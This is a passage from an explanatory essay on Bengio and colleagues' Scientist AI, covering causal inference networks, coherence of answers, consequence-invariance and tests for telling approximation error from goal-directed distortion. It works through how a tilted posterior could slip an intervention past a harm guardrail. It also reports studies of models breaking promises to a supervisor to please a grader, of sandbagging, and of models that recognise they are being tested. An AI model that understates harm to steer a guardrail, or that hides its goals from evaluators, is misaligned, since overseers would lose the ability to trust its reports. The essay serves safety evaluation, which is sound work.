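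Danisman and colleagues instead have the program generate both outcomes for each simulated patient, with the same noise, and train the network to predict the pair. Predicting a pair requires a two-dimensional grid of probabilities, so they used a coarser grid to keep the amount of computation similar. They report that joint training significantly improved both estimates and stated uncertainty in most settings, for individual and average effects. Real data never include both outcomes for one patient, so what the network learns about their connection depends heavily on the prior. The method also connects only the two settings of one treatment, not interventions on different variables, such as do(x) and do(y).

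### What connects the answers to different questions?

MACE-TNP can answer both of the doctor's do-queries, but its loss scores each answer separately, so training does not favour coherent errors over incoherent ones. Suppose one network answers 0.65 to both queries, which is coherent if A and B are the only candidates, and another answers 0.71 and 0.65, which is not. Every answer is off by 0.03, and the two networks have almost the same excess loss, about 0.004 over the two queries. Training still pushes both networks towards the exact answers, and a very small loss on both queries would limit how incoherent the answers could be.

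The architecture does guarantee some relations between answers. Reordering the patient records, or the variables that the question doesn't mention, leaves the answers unchanged. If X and Y swap places in both the data and the question, the answer also stays the same. These symmetries reduce what the network has to learn, but they constrain the answers less than computing them all from one shared posterior would.

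In the doctor's records, exactly as many patients have only the first condition as have only the second, so swapping the two columns gives the same dataset. A network with these symmetries must therefore give the same answer to both do-queries. It could answer 0.65 to both, which is coherent, or 0.7 to both, which is not. It cannot answer 0.68 and 0.62, because it has no input for the doctor's background knowledge about which condition tends to come first. *Use What You Know* accepts such knowledge, but each entry in its input takes one of three values, so it cannot represent a 60% leaning towards one order.

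MACE-TNP also predicts each result of an intervention independently, so it would give two successes a probability of 0.462 instead of 0.484. A user could avoid this by adding the first result to the input and running the model again, but the architecture does not guarantee that the predicted probability of a second success would rise by the right amount.

MACE-TNP is trained to predict only the outcomes of interventions. Robertson and colleagues trained a separate network, Dont-PFN, to predict observational outcomes from the same prior as Do-PFN, so the answers for P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) come from different sets of weights. They also note that Do-PFN does not derive its answers by applying the do-calculus to an observational distribution.

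A network might still learn to infer the graph internally and use it for every question. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) reports the argument that networks which estimate effects perform causal discovery implicitly. Robertson and colleagues also consider this possible, and found that even a briefly trained Do-PFN did about as well as versions trained only on the correct graph. This shows that the network can extract what it needs for one question, but not that it infers the same graph when the question changes. From its first layer on, MACE-TNP encodes the intervened variable, the outcome and the remaining variables differently, so it processes the whole dataset anew for each pair of intervened variable and outcome.

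### Do the answers agree in practice?

The closest measurement so far concerns observational questions. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN and similar networks on pairs of columns from real tables. In one example, a network predicted a wine's quality rating without knowing its colour. The researchers compared this prediction with the average of the network's predictions for red and white wine, weighted by the probabilities it gave each colour. They also checked whether the joint distribution of two columns stayed the same whichever column was predicted first. Every network failed both checks on every dataset.

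These failures prove that the networks' predictions differ from the true distribution, but not that they differ from the exact posterior. When a network predicts quality without colour, the colour column is missing from the whole table, including the rows the network learns from, so predictions from the exact posterior might also fail the check.

Do-queries allow a cleaner test, because the question can change while the table stays the same. No one seems to have published such a test, but the two-variable experiment of Dhir and colleagues has everything it would need. In that experiment, the outcome's mean under an intervention is zero unless an arrow leads from the intervened variable to the outcome, in which case a known formula gives the mean. Dividing the network's predicted mean by the formula's value gives the weight that the network implicitly puts on the arrow. Asking about both interventions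 gives a weight for each direction. The two weights should add up to at most 1, and to almost exactly 1 when there is plenty of data from a model that has an arrow.

Dhir and colleagues report only how far individual answers are from the exact ones. An evaluator could also compare the error in the sum of the two weights with the error in each weight, over many datasets and several training runs. If the network relied on one internal posterior, it would put too little weight on one direction when it put too much on the other, and the sum would be nearly right. If the errors were independent and of similar size, the error in the sum would typically be about 1.4 times as large as the error in either weight. With more variables, the evaluator could use the feasibility test instead.

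Some networks have a more convenient output for this purpose. The one in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) returns a distribution over possible values of the causal quantity itself. For the doctor's first question, an ideal network of this type would assign probability 0.6 to the value 0.8 and probability 0.4 to the value 0.5, so an evaluator could read off the weights.

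Good predictions on ordinary data cannot replace such a test. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of coloured digits in which hue was correlated with the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the classifiers disagreed with the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate at which hue-based labels would disagree with them. The experiment tests whether a network's answers under intervention are correct, not whether they are consistent with each other.

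Language models are closer to what the Scientist AI's Predictor would be, since both work with statements. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) examined 12 open-weight models with 3 to 73 billion parameters, released in 2024 and early 2025. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate how strongly the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They applied the probes to pairs of statements about city locations, medical treatments or word meanings, and to conditionals of the form "Given x, P".

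At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent, meaning that a single joint distribution could produce all three sets of probabilities, but most were close. The typical adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was 1.5 percentage points per probability for city locations, 5.2 for medical treatments and 6.2 for word meanings. Some of the incoherence may come from the probes rather than the models. The coherence standard comes from a three-valued logic in which "Given x, P" can never be more probable than P alone, whereas an ordinary conditional probability can be higher. The conditionals are about learning that x is true, not making it true, so the results do not show how well such models distinguish P(y | x) from P(y | do(x)).

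## Can causal answers be coherent and still serve a goal?

A system whose answers all come from one posterior is coherent, whatever determined the weights in that posterior. Suppose that y=1 is now a harm, and that a guardrail blocks any intervention that makes it more than 60% likely. With the correct weights, the predicted harm of do(x=1) is 0.68, so the guardrail blocks it. A system with a preference for letting the intervention go ahead could multiply the weight of graph A, which predicts more harm, by one quarter. After rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, the weight of graph A is

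(0.6 × ¼) / (0.6 × ¼ + 0.4) = 0.15 / 0.55 = 0.27

The predicted harm falls to 0.58, and the guardrail allows the intervention.

| Quantity | Exact posterior | Tilted posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of graph A | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| P(y=1 \| do(x=1)) | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| P(y=1 \| do(x=0)) | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| P(x=1 \| do(y=1)) | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| P(y=1 \| x=1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Harm in two patients out of two under do(x=1) | 0.484 | 0.356 |
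| Harm in the second patient, after harm in the first | 0.712 | 0.613 |

The tilted answers satisfy every relation that the exact ones do. The answers for do(x=1) and do(y=1) still add up to 1.3, the patient records still fit, and the prediction for the second patient rises by the right amount after a harm. The same holds for any number of graphs if the system multiplies each weight by e^(−λh), where h is the harm that the graph predicts and λ is the strength of the preference. (In the example, λ is about 4.6.)

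A faulty sampler can produce the same table with no preference involved. If a GFlowNet's training runs seldom reach graph A, the network may draw A in 27% of its samples. To reduce the risk of missing good theories, Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. That would include both of the doctor's graphs but would not ensure that they get the right weights.

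A fixed tilt is equivalent to a different prior, so evidence can overcome it, but here only after patients have been harmed. Each harm under do(x=1) is 1.6 times as probable under graph A as under graph B, so three harmed patients in a row would bring the weight of A back to 0.61. To keep predicting 0.58, the system would have to shrink the weight of A further after each harm, which would violate the rule for learning from results.

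The goal may also belong to a person. Someone who wanted the intervention approved could give graph A a prior weight of 0.27, and a perfectly trained system would then report 0.58 with zero loss. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the formal specification of the Scientist AI, excludes such cases by assuming that nobody has engineered the prior or the data to steer decisions.

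### Incoherence without a goal

Incoherent answers are no better evidence of a goal than coherent ones. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven frontier language models on questions that depend on an unstated fact. In one, a model reads newspaper reports and judges whether a textile plant will close, without knowing which newspapers are careful. In separate calls, the model gives the probability of closure, the probability that a given newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. By the law of total probability, the first answer should equal the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each case is.

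The most coherent models were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whose direct answers differed from their own weighted averages by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. In four of the seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol to a small degree, some incoherence persisted when Potash reworded the questions. This incoherence mostly varied from item to item, though Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be slightly above its weighted averages and Gemini 3.8 Flash's slightly below. None of the models had anything obvious to gain from a textile plant closing, so the test could hardly have revealed a goal, but it does show that persistent incoherence can arise without one.

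The test also included a few do-queries about batteries, where the production line affected both how technicians charged a battery and how long it lasted. The models' answers almost always matched their own adjustments for the production line. The two clear exceptions came from DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3, on the same item. DeepSeek made the common mistake of giving the observed rate among slowly charged batteries, 0.6735, instead of the rate if slow charging were imposed, 0.605. When asked separately, it had given every number needed to calculate the correct answer.

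Coherent answers were often wrong too. When the direct answer nearly matched the weighted average, it missed the truth by 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, depending on the model, which is about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. When the two disagreed strongly, the error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large. The link between disagreement and error is partly arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

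Limited computation explains at least some incoherence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning. Reasoning removes most of the discrepancy and keeps their answers consistent over ten pieces of evidence. Potash found that models were no more coherent when they reasoned for longer about the same question. The two findings are compatible if some reasoning helps a lot and more of it adds little.

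### Does training on a reward create a goal?

GFlowNets learn from a reward, but whether that could give them a goal depends on where the reward comes from. A program can calculate a graph's reward from the prior and stored data, and nothing that happens to the doctor's next patient changes it. In the earlier example, graph A had a reward of 5.4 and graph B a reward of 3.6. If A's reward were 1.35 instead, a GFlowNet would learn the tilted weights. If someone arrived at 1.35 by checking which rewards led to more approved interventions, the same algorithm would be training on consequences.

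Reinforcement learning often rewards an agent for the consequences of its actions. Bengio and colleagues (2025) write that a reward-maximising agent changes the world to increase its reward, whereas their system would change only its own parameters. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the training as rewarding hypotheses for their explanatory power, and never rewarding answers for their real-world consequences.

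*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives evidence that training on a reward can make a model pursue the reward itself. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. One copy of each version was trained on synthetic documents describing a grader, the process that scores the model's outputs, that rewards finishing the task. A second copy was trained on documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. For a late version, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

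A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so Højmark and colleagues had to change the models' beliefs to tell the two apart. Similarly, the table of causal answers cannot show whether a preference or a faulty sampler produced them.

A small graph sampler seems unlikely to become a reward-seeker, since its inputs are arrows between variables and it has no apparent way to represent a grader. The Scientist AI's Predictor might be able to represent one, because it would learn from statements about the whole world, including AI training. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy mathematical model, suggests that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. The Predictor's training would be extremely varied, but it is unclear whether this result applies to training without RL.

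If the loss never depends on events after the Predictor gives its answers, even a Predictor that pursued a low loss could achieve it only by matching the posterior. But if the designers kept whichever version was most accurate in use, a Predictor could do well by making the world more predictable.

### Consequence-invariance

Requirement 3.36 of the specification rules out that kind of selection. The objective, the update rule and the choice between saved versions must not reward or penalise a Predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. Training may still teach the Predictor to forecast consequences, and any effects of its answers that people later observe can enter the data for a future training run as ordinary observations.

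Bengio and colleagues also define a formal property called consequence-invariance. Let σ be a reversible rearrangement of all possible worlds that leaves the past as it is and keeps the prior probability of every event the same. Flipping all future coin tosses is an example. If σx and σy are the rearranged versions of x and y, a Predictor is consequence-invariant when

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every such σ

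Its answers then cannot favour one of two futures that differ only by such a rearrangement. The exact posterior has this property because the data belong to the past and σ preserves the prior. A real network will almost certainly lack this property because its errors are asymmetric, so the specification requires symmetry only in training. The objective must give Q and its rearranged version the same loss, and the training steps must treat them alike.

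Bengio and colleagues illustrate the property with a random walk. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the probability that it moves right equals the released forecast, as long as the forecast lies between ¼ and ¾. Any forecast in that range therefore comes true, and a system could use its forecasts to steer. To bring the marker to position +5, it would forecast ¾ whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and ¼ whenever it is to the right. Swapping left and right is one of the allowed rearrangements, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

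Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z)

If it forecasts ¾ at −2, it must forecast ¼ at +2. The property therefore rules out steering to +5, which requires forecasting ¾ at both.

Steering to position 0 is still possible, because a pull towards the centre from both sides satisfies the equation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has and whether the Predictor's limited set of questions can express them. They call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. The example also assumes that all possible forecasts have the same prior probability.

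The doctor's tilted posterior is also consequence-invariant, although Bengio and colleagues do not discuss such a case. Their definitions count causal models as part of the past, so σ does not change them, and multiplying their weights by fixed factors preserves the equation. The tilt does violate Requirement 3.34, under which only the exact posterior may have zero loss.

### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

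In practice, training stops before the loss reaches zero, so the specification also needs an argument about imperfect Predictors. Under its definition, a Predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The definition does not include intent.

Bengio and colleagues consider harms such as escape from human oversight, which would take many misjudgements that all support the same plan, or a few very large ones. They argue that few of the Predictors with a given loss have such a pattern of errors. Training receives no signal about the harm, so it has no reason to seek out those few. Their theorem states that at every step of training,

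P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

If all the Predictors that random initialisation could produce were sorted into narrow bands by loss, R_shell would be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous Predictors within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

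The proof is short because a limit that holds in every band also holds for the average over bands. Showing that R_shell and C_bad are small is harder, and researchers cannot compute either one directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not confirm it. C_bad could be large if dangerousness correlated with something that training responds to, such as the size of the gradients. LawZero therefore calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

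Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages for each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Bengio has similarly said in a talk that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors.

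### One wrong weight, many wrong answers

Independence is a poor assumption for a system that answers every question from one set of graph weights. Bengio and colleagues do not apply their bound to this case. In the doctor's example, suppose that 10,000 decisions all depend on whether X causes Y. If the weight of graph A is 0.27, the predicted harm is 0.58 every time, and the guardrail allows 10,000 interventions that it should have blocked. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make this error, the same 1% make all 10,000 misjudgements.

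With only two graphs, the share could be much higher than 1%. The Predictors then differ only in the weight they put on graph A, and just two weights are compatible with a given loss, one too high and one too low. Up to half of the possibilities in a band could therefore understate the harm.

An appendix to the specification allows for this. It counts only the effective number of independent errors that a harm requires, which here is one. It also warns that dangerous Predictors may be much less rare if the dangerous errors barely affect the loss. But the argument in the main text relies on a harm needing many coordinated errors, and the design makes some of that coordination automatic. Under Requirement 3.32, every future event must follow a mechanism that also governs some past event. This lets the system apply what it has learned to new cases, but it also spreads a mistake about one mechanism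 to every case that involves it.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that intention can be recognised when a system reliably produces an outcome that it would almost never reach without aiming for it. But when answers come from shared weights, a single mistake can cause 10,000 matching errors without any such aim, so coordinated errors are weak evidence of intent.

The best reply is that such a mistake raises the training loss. Under a logarithmic loss, answering 0.58 instead of 0.68 adds about 0.02. If the Predictor makes this error on one question in 10,000, the average loss rises by only two millionths. If it makes the error on every question, the average rises by 0.02, and training on each question pushes the same weight back towards 0.6. Requirement 5.17 also guarantees safety questions a minimum share of the training. Shared errors should therefore be among the first that training corrects,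 as long as they affect the loss. This error can't be detected from patient records alone, or from the loss of a GFlowNet that rarely visits graph A during training.

A shared error should also be visible in the system's explanations. The Explainer has to name the claims that a prediction depends on, so an auditor could ask how probable it is that X causes Y. If the answer is 0.27, the auditor has one number to check, instead of the 10,000 checks that 10,000 unrelated errors would need. To recognize 0.27 as wrong, the auditor would still need an independent reason to expect 0.6.

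Finally, the error has to favour the harm, because too much weight on graph A would only make the guardrail too strict. This requirement does little more than halve the risk when the harm depends on one mechanism. But if the harm depends on ten independent mechanisms, and each error is equally likely to go either way, all ten errors favour the harm in only one case out of 1,024. Dangerous Predictors may well be rare, but how rare depends on the number of independent mechanisms behind a harm, which can be far smaller than the number of questions.

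### A hidden actor in the posterior

Even the exact posterior could include a hypothesis that explains all the data and also encodes hidden goals, a concern that Bengio and colleagues (2025) attribute to Paul Christiano. They expect such hypotheses to have little weight, because describing an agent makes a theory longer. Suppose a hypothesis fits the records as well as its rivals but falsely predicts that one crucial intervention carries no risk. If ten extra bits reduce its weight to about 1/1,024, it lowers the predicted harm of 0.68 by less than 0.001. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a network with limited computing power would predict less accurately if it used some of that power to plan for hidden goals. They say the threat needs more research.

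The 2026 specification considers the case where the data really do point to a hidden strategic actor. The exact posterior would include a model of that actor but would not become a strategic actor itself, because nothing in Bayes' rule gives it a preference about its own answers. Bengio and colleagues expect the suspicion to appear in the system's explanations and to make the guardrail more cautious, because a hypothesis that includes a malicious actor also predicts the harm that actor would do. For example, the doctor might see a 10% chance that someone has falsified the records to hide a risk of 0.95. The predicted harm would rise from 0.68 to 0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.71.

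This reply works only for hypotheses that predict the harm. A hypothesis that predicts no harm at the crucial moment, like the one in Christiano's concern, makes the guardrail less cautious, and only the hypothesis's low prior limits this effect.

The actor could also be a hidden process in the network's weights that gives plausible explanations while understating harm on safety questions. Bengio and colleagues treat such a process as a departure from the exact posterior, as they do when the network gives too much weight to a malicious-actor hypothesis. Protection against either problem depends on how small C_bad and R_shell actually are.

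## Which tests could separate approximation error from goal-directed distortion?

An undertrained sampler and a preference for making the intervention look safe can both produce an answer of 0.58 where the exact posterior gives 0.68. To tell them apart, an evaluator can keep the data and the question fixed, change something else, and see whether the answer moves. Approximation error should respond to changes in training, capacity and samples. Goal-directed distortion should respond to changes in what the answer would bring about. In the doctor's case, with y=1 as the harm, the expected answers for P(y=1 | do(x=1)) are:

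| Change | If poor training is the cause | If a preference is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Longer training | moves towards 0.68 | stays at 0.58 or falls |
| New training runs from other random starting weights | varies between runs | about 0.58 each time |
| y=0 becomes the harm | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Nobody will act on the answer | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The exact answer is 0.68 in every row. The last column assumes a preference that responds to circumstances. A fixed tilt in the graph weights would leave the answer at 0.58 in the last two rows as well. Two more tests, a comparison with the exact posterior and a regression, check for patterns across many graphs or many questions.

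### Comparing the errors with an exact posterior

With up to five variables, an evaluator can list all the graphs and compute the exact posterior, which gives the size and sign of every error. The size says little about the cause, but the pattern across graphs can say more. If a preference has multiplied each graph's weight by e^(−λh), where h is the harm that the graph predicts, then the sampler's distribution S and the posterior P satisfy

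log S(G) − log P(G) = constant − λh

Errors from goal-directed distortion fall on a straight line when plotted against predicted harm. Two points always lie on a line, so this test cannot separate the two explanations for the doctor's two graphs. With 29,281 graphs, a close fit would be hard to attribute to chance. The errors of an undertrained sampler should instead depend on features of its training, such as how many arrows a graph has or how late the sampler first reached it.

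Those features can correlate with predicted harm. A graph without arrows predicts that interventions do nothing, so graphs with many arrows will often predict more harm. A sampler that tends to stop too early draws too few graphs with many arrows, so it understates harm even without a preference for doing so. Comparing only graphs with the same number of arrows reduces this problem.

The evaluator also has to know the system's prior, because an accurate system appears wrong when measured against a different one. If someone has tilted the prior itself and the evaluator copies it, the comparison won't reveal the tilt. A system can also be accurate on problems with five variables and distorted on problems with fifty. The log-ratio checks on pairs of graphs can be used on larger problems, but they only test the pairs that the evaluator compares.

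### More samples, longer training, larger networks

Sampling error is the easiest to rule out because it shrinks as the sampler draws more graphs. If the answer still settles at 0.58 with more graphs, sampling error does not explain that value.

Longer training and larger networks should then reduce the remaining error, but ordinary error can also level off. Hu and colleagues showed that gradient descent cannot detect some errors and that more training may not remove them. A plateau may therefore mean only that the network is too small or that training never visits graph A. The evaluator can check by enlarging the network or starting some training runs at graph A.

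An error that shrinks may still be goal-directed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests (sandbagging). Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so the improvement did not show which models were.

The evaluator's choice of training target therefore matters. Training on correct answers can remove either kind of error. Training on the system's own reward should remove approximation error, but if that reward contains the tilt, the sampler will learn the tilt more exactly. Distortion can even grow with training. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 from later in a reinforcement learning run sided more with the grader, on average over 14 coding evaluations, while the balance between other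 parties changed comparatively little.

### Fresh seeds and different architectures

Training the same design several times from different random starting weights, or seeds, divides the error into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose ten networks give answers that average 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a bias of −0.08. The squared bias is 0.0064 and the variance is 0.0025, so variance makes up 28% of the mean squared error. A preference that comes from the reward should recur in every run and appear as bias, while errors from random starting weights should mostly appear as variance.

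But ordinary errors can also recur. All ten networks may share an architecture that favours sparse graphs, or training data in which harm is rare. If the bias disappears with a different architecture, the original architecture probably caused it. If the bias remains, the data, the prior or the reward is a more likely cause.

Variance can also include goal-directed distortion. If one run in ten acquired a preference, its answers would differ from the rest, and the formula would count that difference as variance. The safety argument for the Scientist AI concerns such rare runs, so an evaluator should examine outliers individually before averaging the results.

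Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the same decomposition to language models. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times without retraining it, using different random choices during generation, and measured the share of the error that came from variance. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, that share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a toy task where networks learned to imitate an optimisation algorithm, bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased.

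Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and that bias might dominate where the objective is badly specified. An example of a badly specified objective would be a reward that discourages predicting harm.

Variance's share of the squared error also depends on how many answers someone combines. Suppose a guardrail's harm estimates have a bias of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Variance then accounts for 90% of the squared error in one answer but only 8% in the average of 100 independent answers, because averaging makes the variance a hundred times smaller and leaves the bias unchanged. In the experiments with o4-mini, averaging also reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers without changing the bias. Most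 of the damage a guardrail does over thousands of decisions could therefore come from a bias that looks negligible in any single answer.

### Swapping which outcome is the harm

The most direct test is to change which outcome counts as harmful and repeat the question about y=1. Under do(x=1), y=0 has probability 0.2 in graph A and 0.5 in graph B. If y=0 is the harm, graph A now predicts less harm than graph B, so the same preference multiplies graph A's weight by 4 instead of ¼. That weight becomes 2.4 / 2.8 = 0.86, and the answer rises from 0.58 to 0.76. An undertrained sampler gives 0.58 both times. Differences in rarity or difficulty cannot explain the change, because the question and the data are the same.

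Telling the system about the swap is difficult. A small graph sampler has no input for what counts as harm. A system that works with statements, like the Scientist AI's Predictor, could be told in the question, but it might then recognise that it is being tested. That is one reason Højmark and colleagues instead changed their models' beliefs by training them on synthetic documents.

Their first attempts failed in an instructive way. When the documents described the wishes of only one party, a model trained to please a particular party shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the test could not identify the model's real target. The reasoning of these models showed why. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, on reading that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave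 two parties opposite wishes and trained a second copy with the wishes reversed. If r₁ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it, and r₂ is the rate after the reversal, their measure is

logit r₁ − logit r₂

For the broken promises described earlier, the gap is about 4.2 for the late version of o3 and about 0.7 for the early one.

They then tested the revised method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b with known targets: one trained to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target in all three. An evaluator of causal answers would need a similar check, because a swap that changes nothing could mean that the system has no preference, or that the information about the new harm didn't reach the part of the network that produces the answer.

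The swap can also mislead by changing the model's beliefs about medicine. If documents describe y=0 as a harm, the model may infer that doctors try to prevent it and that it is therefore rarer. An arbitrary penalty, such as a fine the hospital pays for one of the outcomes, would carry less medical information.

### Changing what the answer is for

An evaluator can also change only how the answer will be used, while keeping the harm the same. The system receives the same records and question twice. In the first version it is told that the answer will be filed in an archive nobody reads, and in the second that the guardrail will act on it. The exact posterior gives the same answer in both versions, as long as the stated use is not evidence about the patient. A system that understates harm to influence the decision has a reason to do so only in the second version.

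Any rewording can shift the answer a little, so the evaluator needs a baseline from rewordings that don't change the stakes. If those move the answer by about 0.01, a shift of 0.10 between archive and guardrail is well above the baseline.

But the stated use often carries information. For example, doctors who need an urgent decision may have sicker patients. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome, in which case the two versions have different correct answers. Both problems are smaller when the outcome already exists but is not in the system's data, as with the results of a completed trial.

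The system may also recognize that it is being tested, which is a harder problem to fix. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models, including GPT-5.5, that treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a trap and sided with the user for that reason. These are selected examples and do not show how often this happens, but because of them, a test that finds no goal-directed distortion is only weak evidence that there is none.

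A positive result could come from a well-intentioned system, such as one that exaggerates harm out of caution when lives are at stake. This would still be goal-directed distortion, and it would make the guardrail's threshold mean something different in each context.

### Do the errors follow the consequences?

With exact answers to many questions, an evaluator can look for a relationship between errors and consequences. For question i, let eᵢ be the system's answer minus the exact one. Let vᵢ be the value, under a suspected goal, of the consequences that a lower answer would have. A simple regression is

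eᵢ = b₀ + b₁vᵢ + b₂rᵢ + b₃dᵢ + noise

where rᵢ is the rarity of the outcome in training and dᵢ the difficulty of the question, measured for example by how far the graphs disagree. If the errors come only from approximation, b₁ should be near zero once rarity and difficulty are in the equation. If the system understates harm where that pays, b₁ should be negative.

A sharper version of the test uses the guardrail's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. A system that distorts only to change decisions gains nothing when the exact answer is 0.3, because the guardrail allows the action anyway. When the exact answer is 0.95, changing the decision would require an error so large that someone might notice. The system's errors should therefore be concentrated where the exact answer is just above 0.6, and they should move if the evaluator moves the threshold to 0.8. There is no reason to expect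 ordinary error to follow the threshold, and a fixed tilt does not follow it either, so the absence of this pattern rules out only distortion that depends on the threshold.

Both versions depend on the evaluator's list of suspected goals and alternative causes. Any omitted cause that is correlated with vᵢ will make b₁ look like evidence of a goal. Testing many goals also raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

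Human forecasters do distort their forecasts in this way. A question such as "will this happen by 2030?" can be settled early if the event happens, but only at the deadline if it does not. Suppose a forecaster thinks the event has a probability of 0.5, wants to minimise squared error, and cares only 80% as much about a score that arrives at the deadline. Their best forecast is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.56. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports strong evidence that time preferences affect real forecasts, even though the median forecast it studied looked only 118 days ahead. It suggests that a wish to be honest may keep such distortions small. Researchers need to know what the forecaster stood to gain to detect these distortions, because the forecasts alone would just look miscalibrated.

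### When 29 of 40 errors understate harm

A simpler test counts only the direction of the errors. Suppose an evaluator knows the exact answers to 40 questions about harm, and the system is too low on 29 of them and too high on 11. If every error were independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of at least 29 understatements would be

Σ C(40, k) / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0032, summing over k from 29 to 40

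where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 40. The probability of an imbalance this large in either direction is 0.0064. Under those assumptions, chance is a poor explanation.

Rare harms give the same result even when the network has no goal. Suppose each question concerns a different kind of case, the exact probability of harm is 0.003, and the network has learned from 100 simulated cases of each kind. The probability that none of the 100 includes a harm is 0.997¹⁰⁰ = 0.74. A network that reproduces the frequencies it has seen will then answer zero, which is too low. If any of the 100 includes a harm, it will answer 0.01 or more, which is too high. The errors average out to zero, but about 30 of the 40 answers will understate harm.

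To allow for this, the evaluator can pair each question with one about a harmless outcome, such as an unusually quick recovery, that has the same exact probability and the same number of training cases. If rarity is the whole explanation, the harm question should get the lower answer in about half of the pairs whose answers differ. Among 40 such pairs, it would get the lower answer in at least 22 by chance 32% of the time, so a result of 22 would be unremarkable. The probability of at least 29 would again be 0.0032, so rarity alone would not plausibly explain a result of 29.

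Matching does not help if the answers share graph weights. A sampler that gives graph A too little weight understates the harm of do(x=1) and overstates the harm of do(x=0). If all the hospitals share one causal graph, an evaluator who asks about do(x=1) in 29 hospitals and about do(x=0) in 11 will find exactly 29 understatements. All 29 come from the same wrong weight, and the evaluator's choice of questions determined the count.

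In a less extreme case, the 40 questions might depend on eight independent weights, with five questions for each. If six of the eight weights err towards less harm, 30 answers will understate the harm. The probability of at least six doing so by chance is 37/256, or about 0.14, so this result would be weak evidence of distortion. The evaluator should therefore group the questions by the arrows they depend on, and count groups instead of answers.

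### Measures of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general measure, based on how much better someone can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. Because the system may pursue the goal imperfectly, the calculation uses whichever level of competence best fits its choices. In the paper's example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The average log-probability of its moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50 assuming it is after the cheese, and log ½ = −0.69 assuming it moves at random. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

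If the direction of each error counts as a choice, the system with 29 understatements out of 40 scores 0.10 out of a possible 0.69 by the same calculation. A network that had no goal but had seen few harms would score about the same, because the measure describes how well a goal predicts behaviour, whatever the cause.

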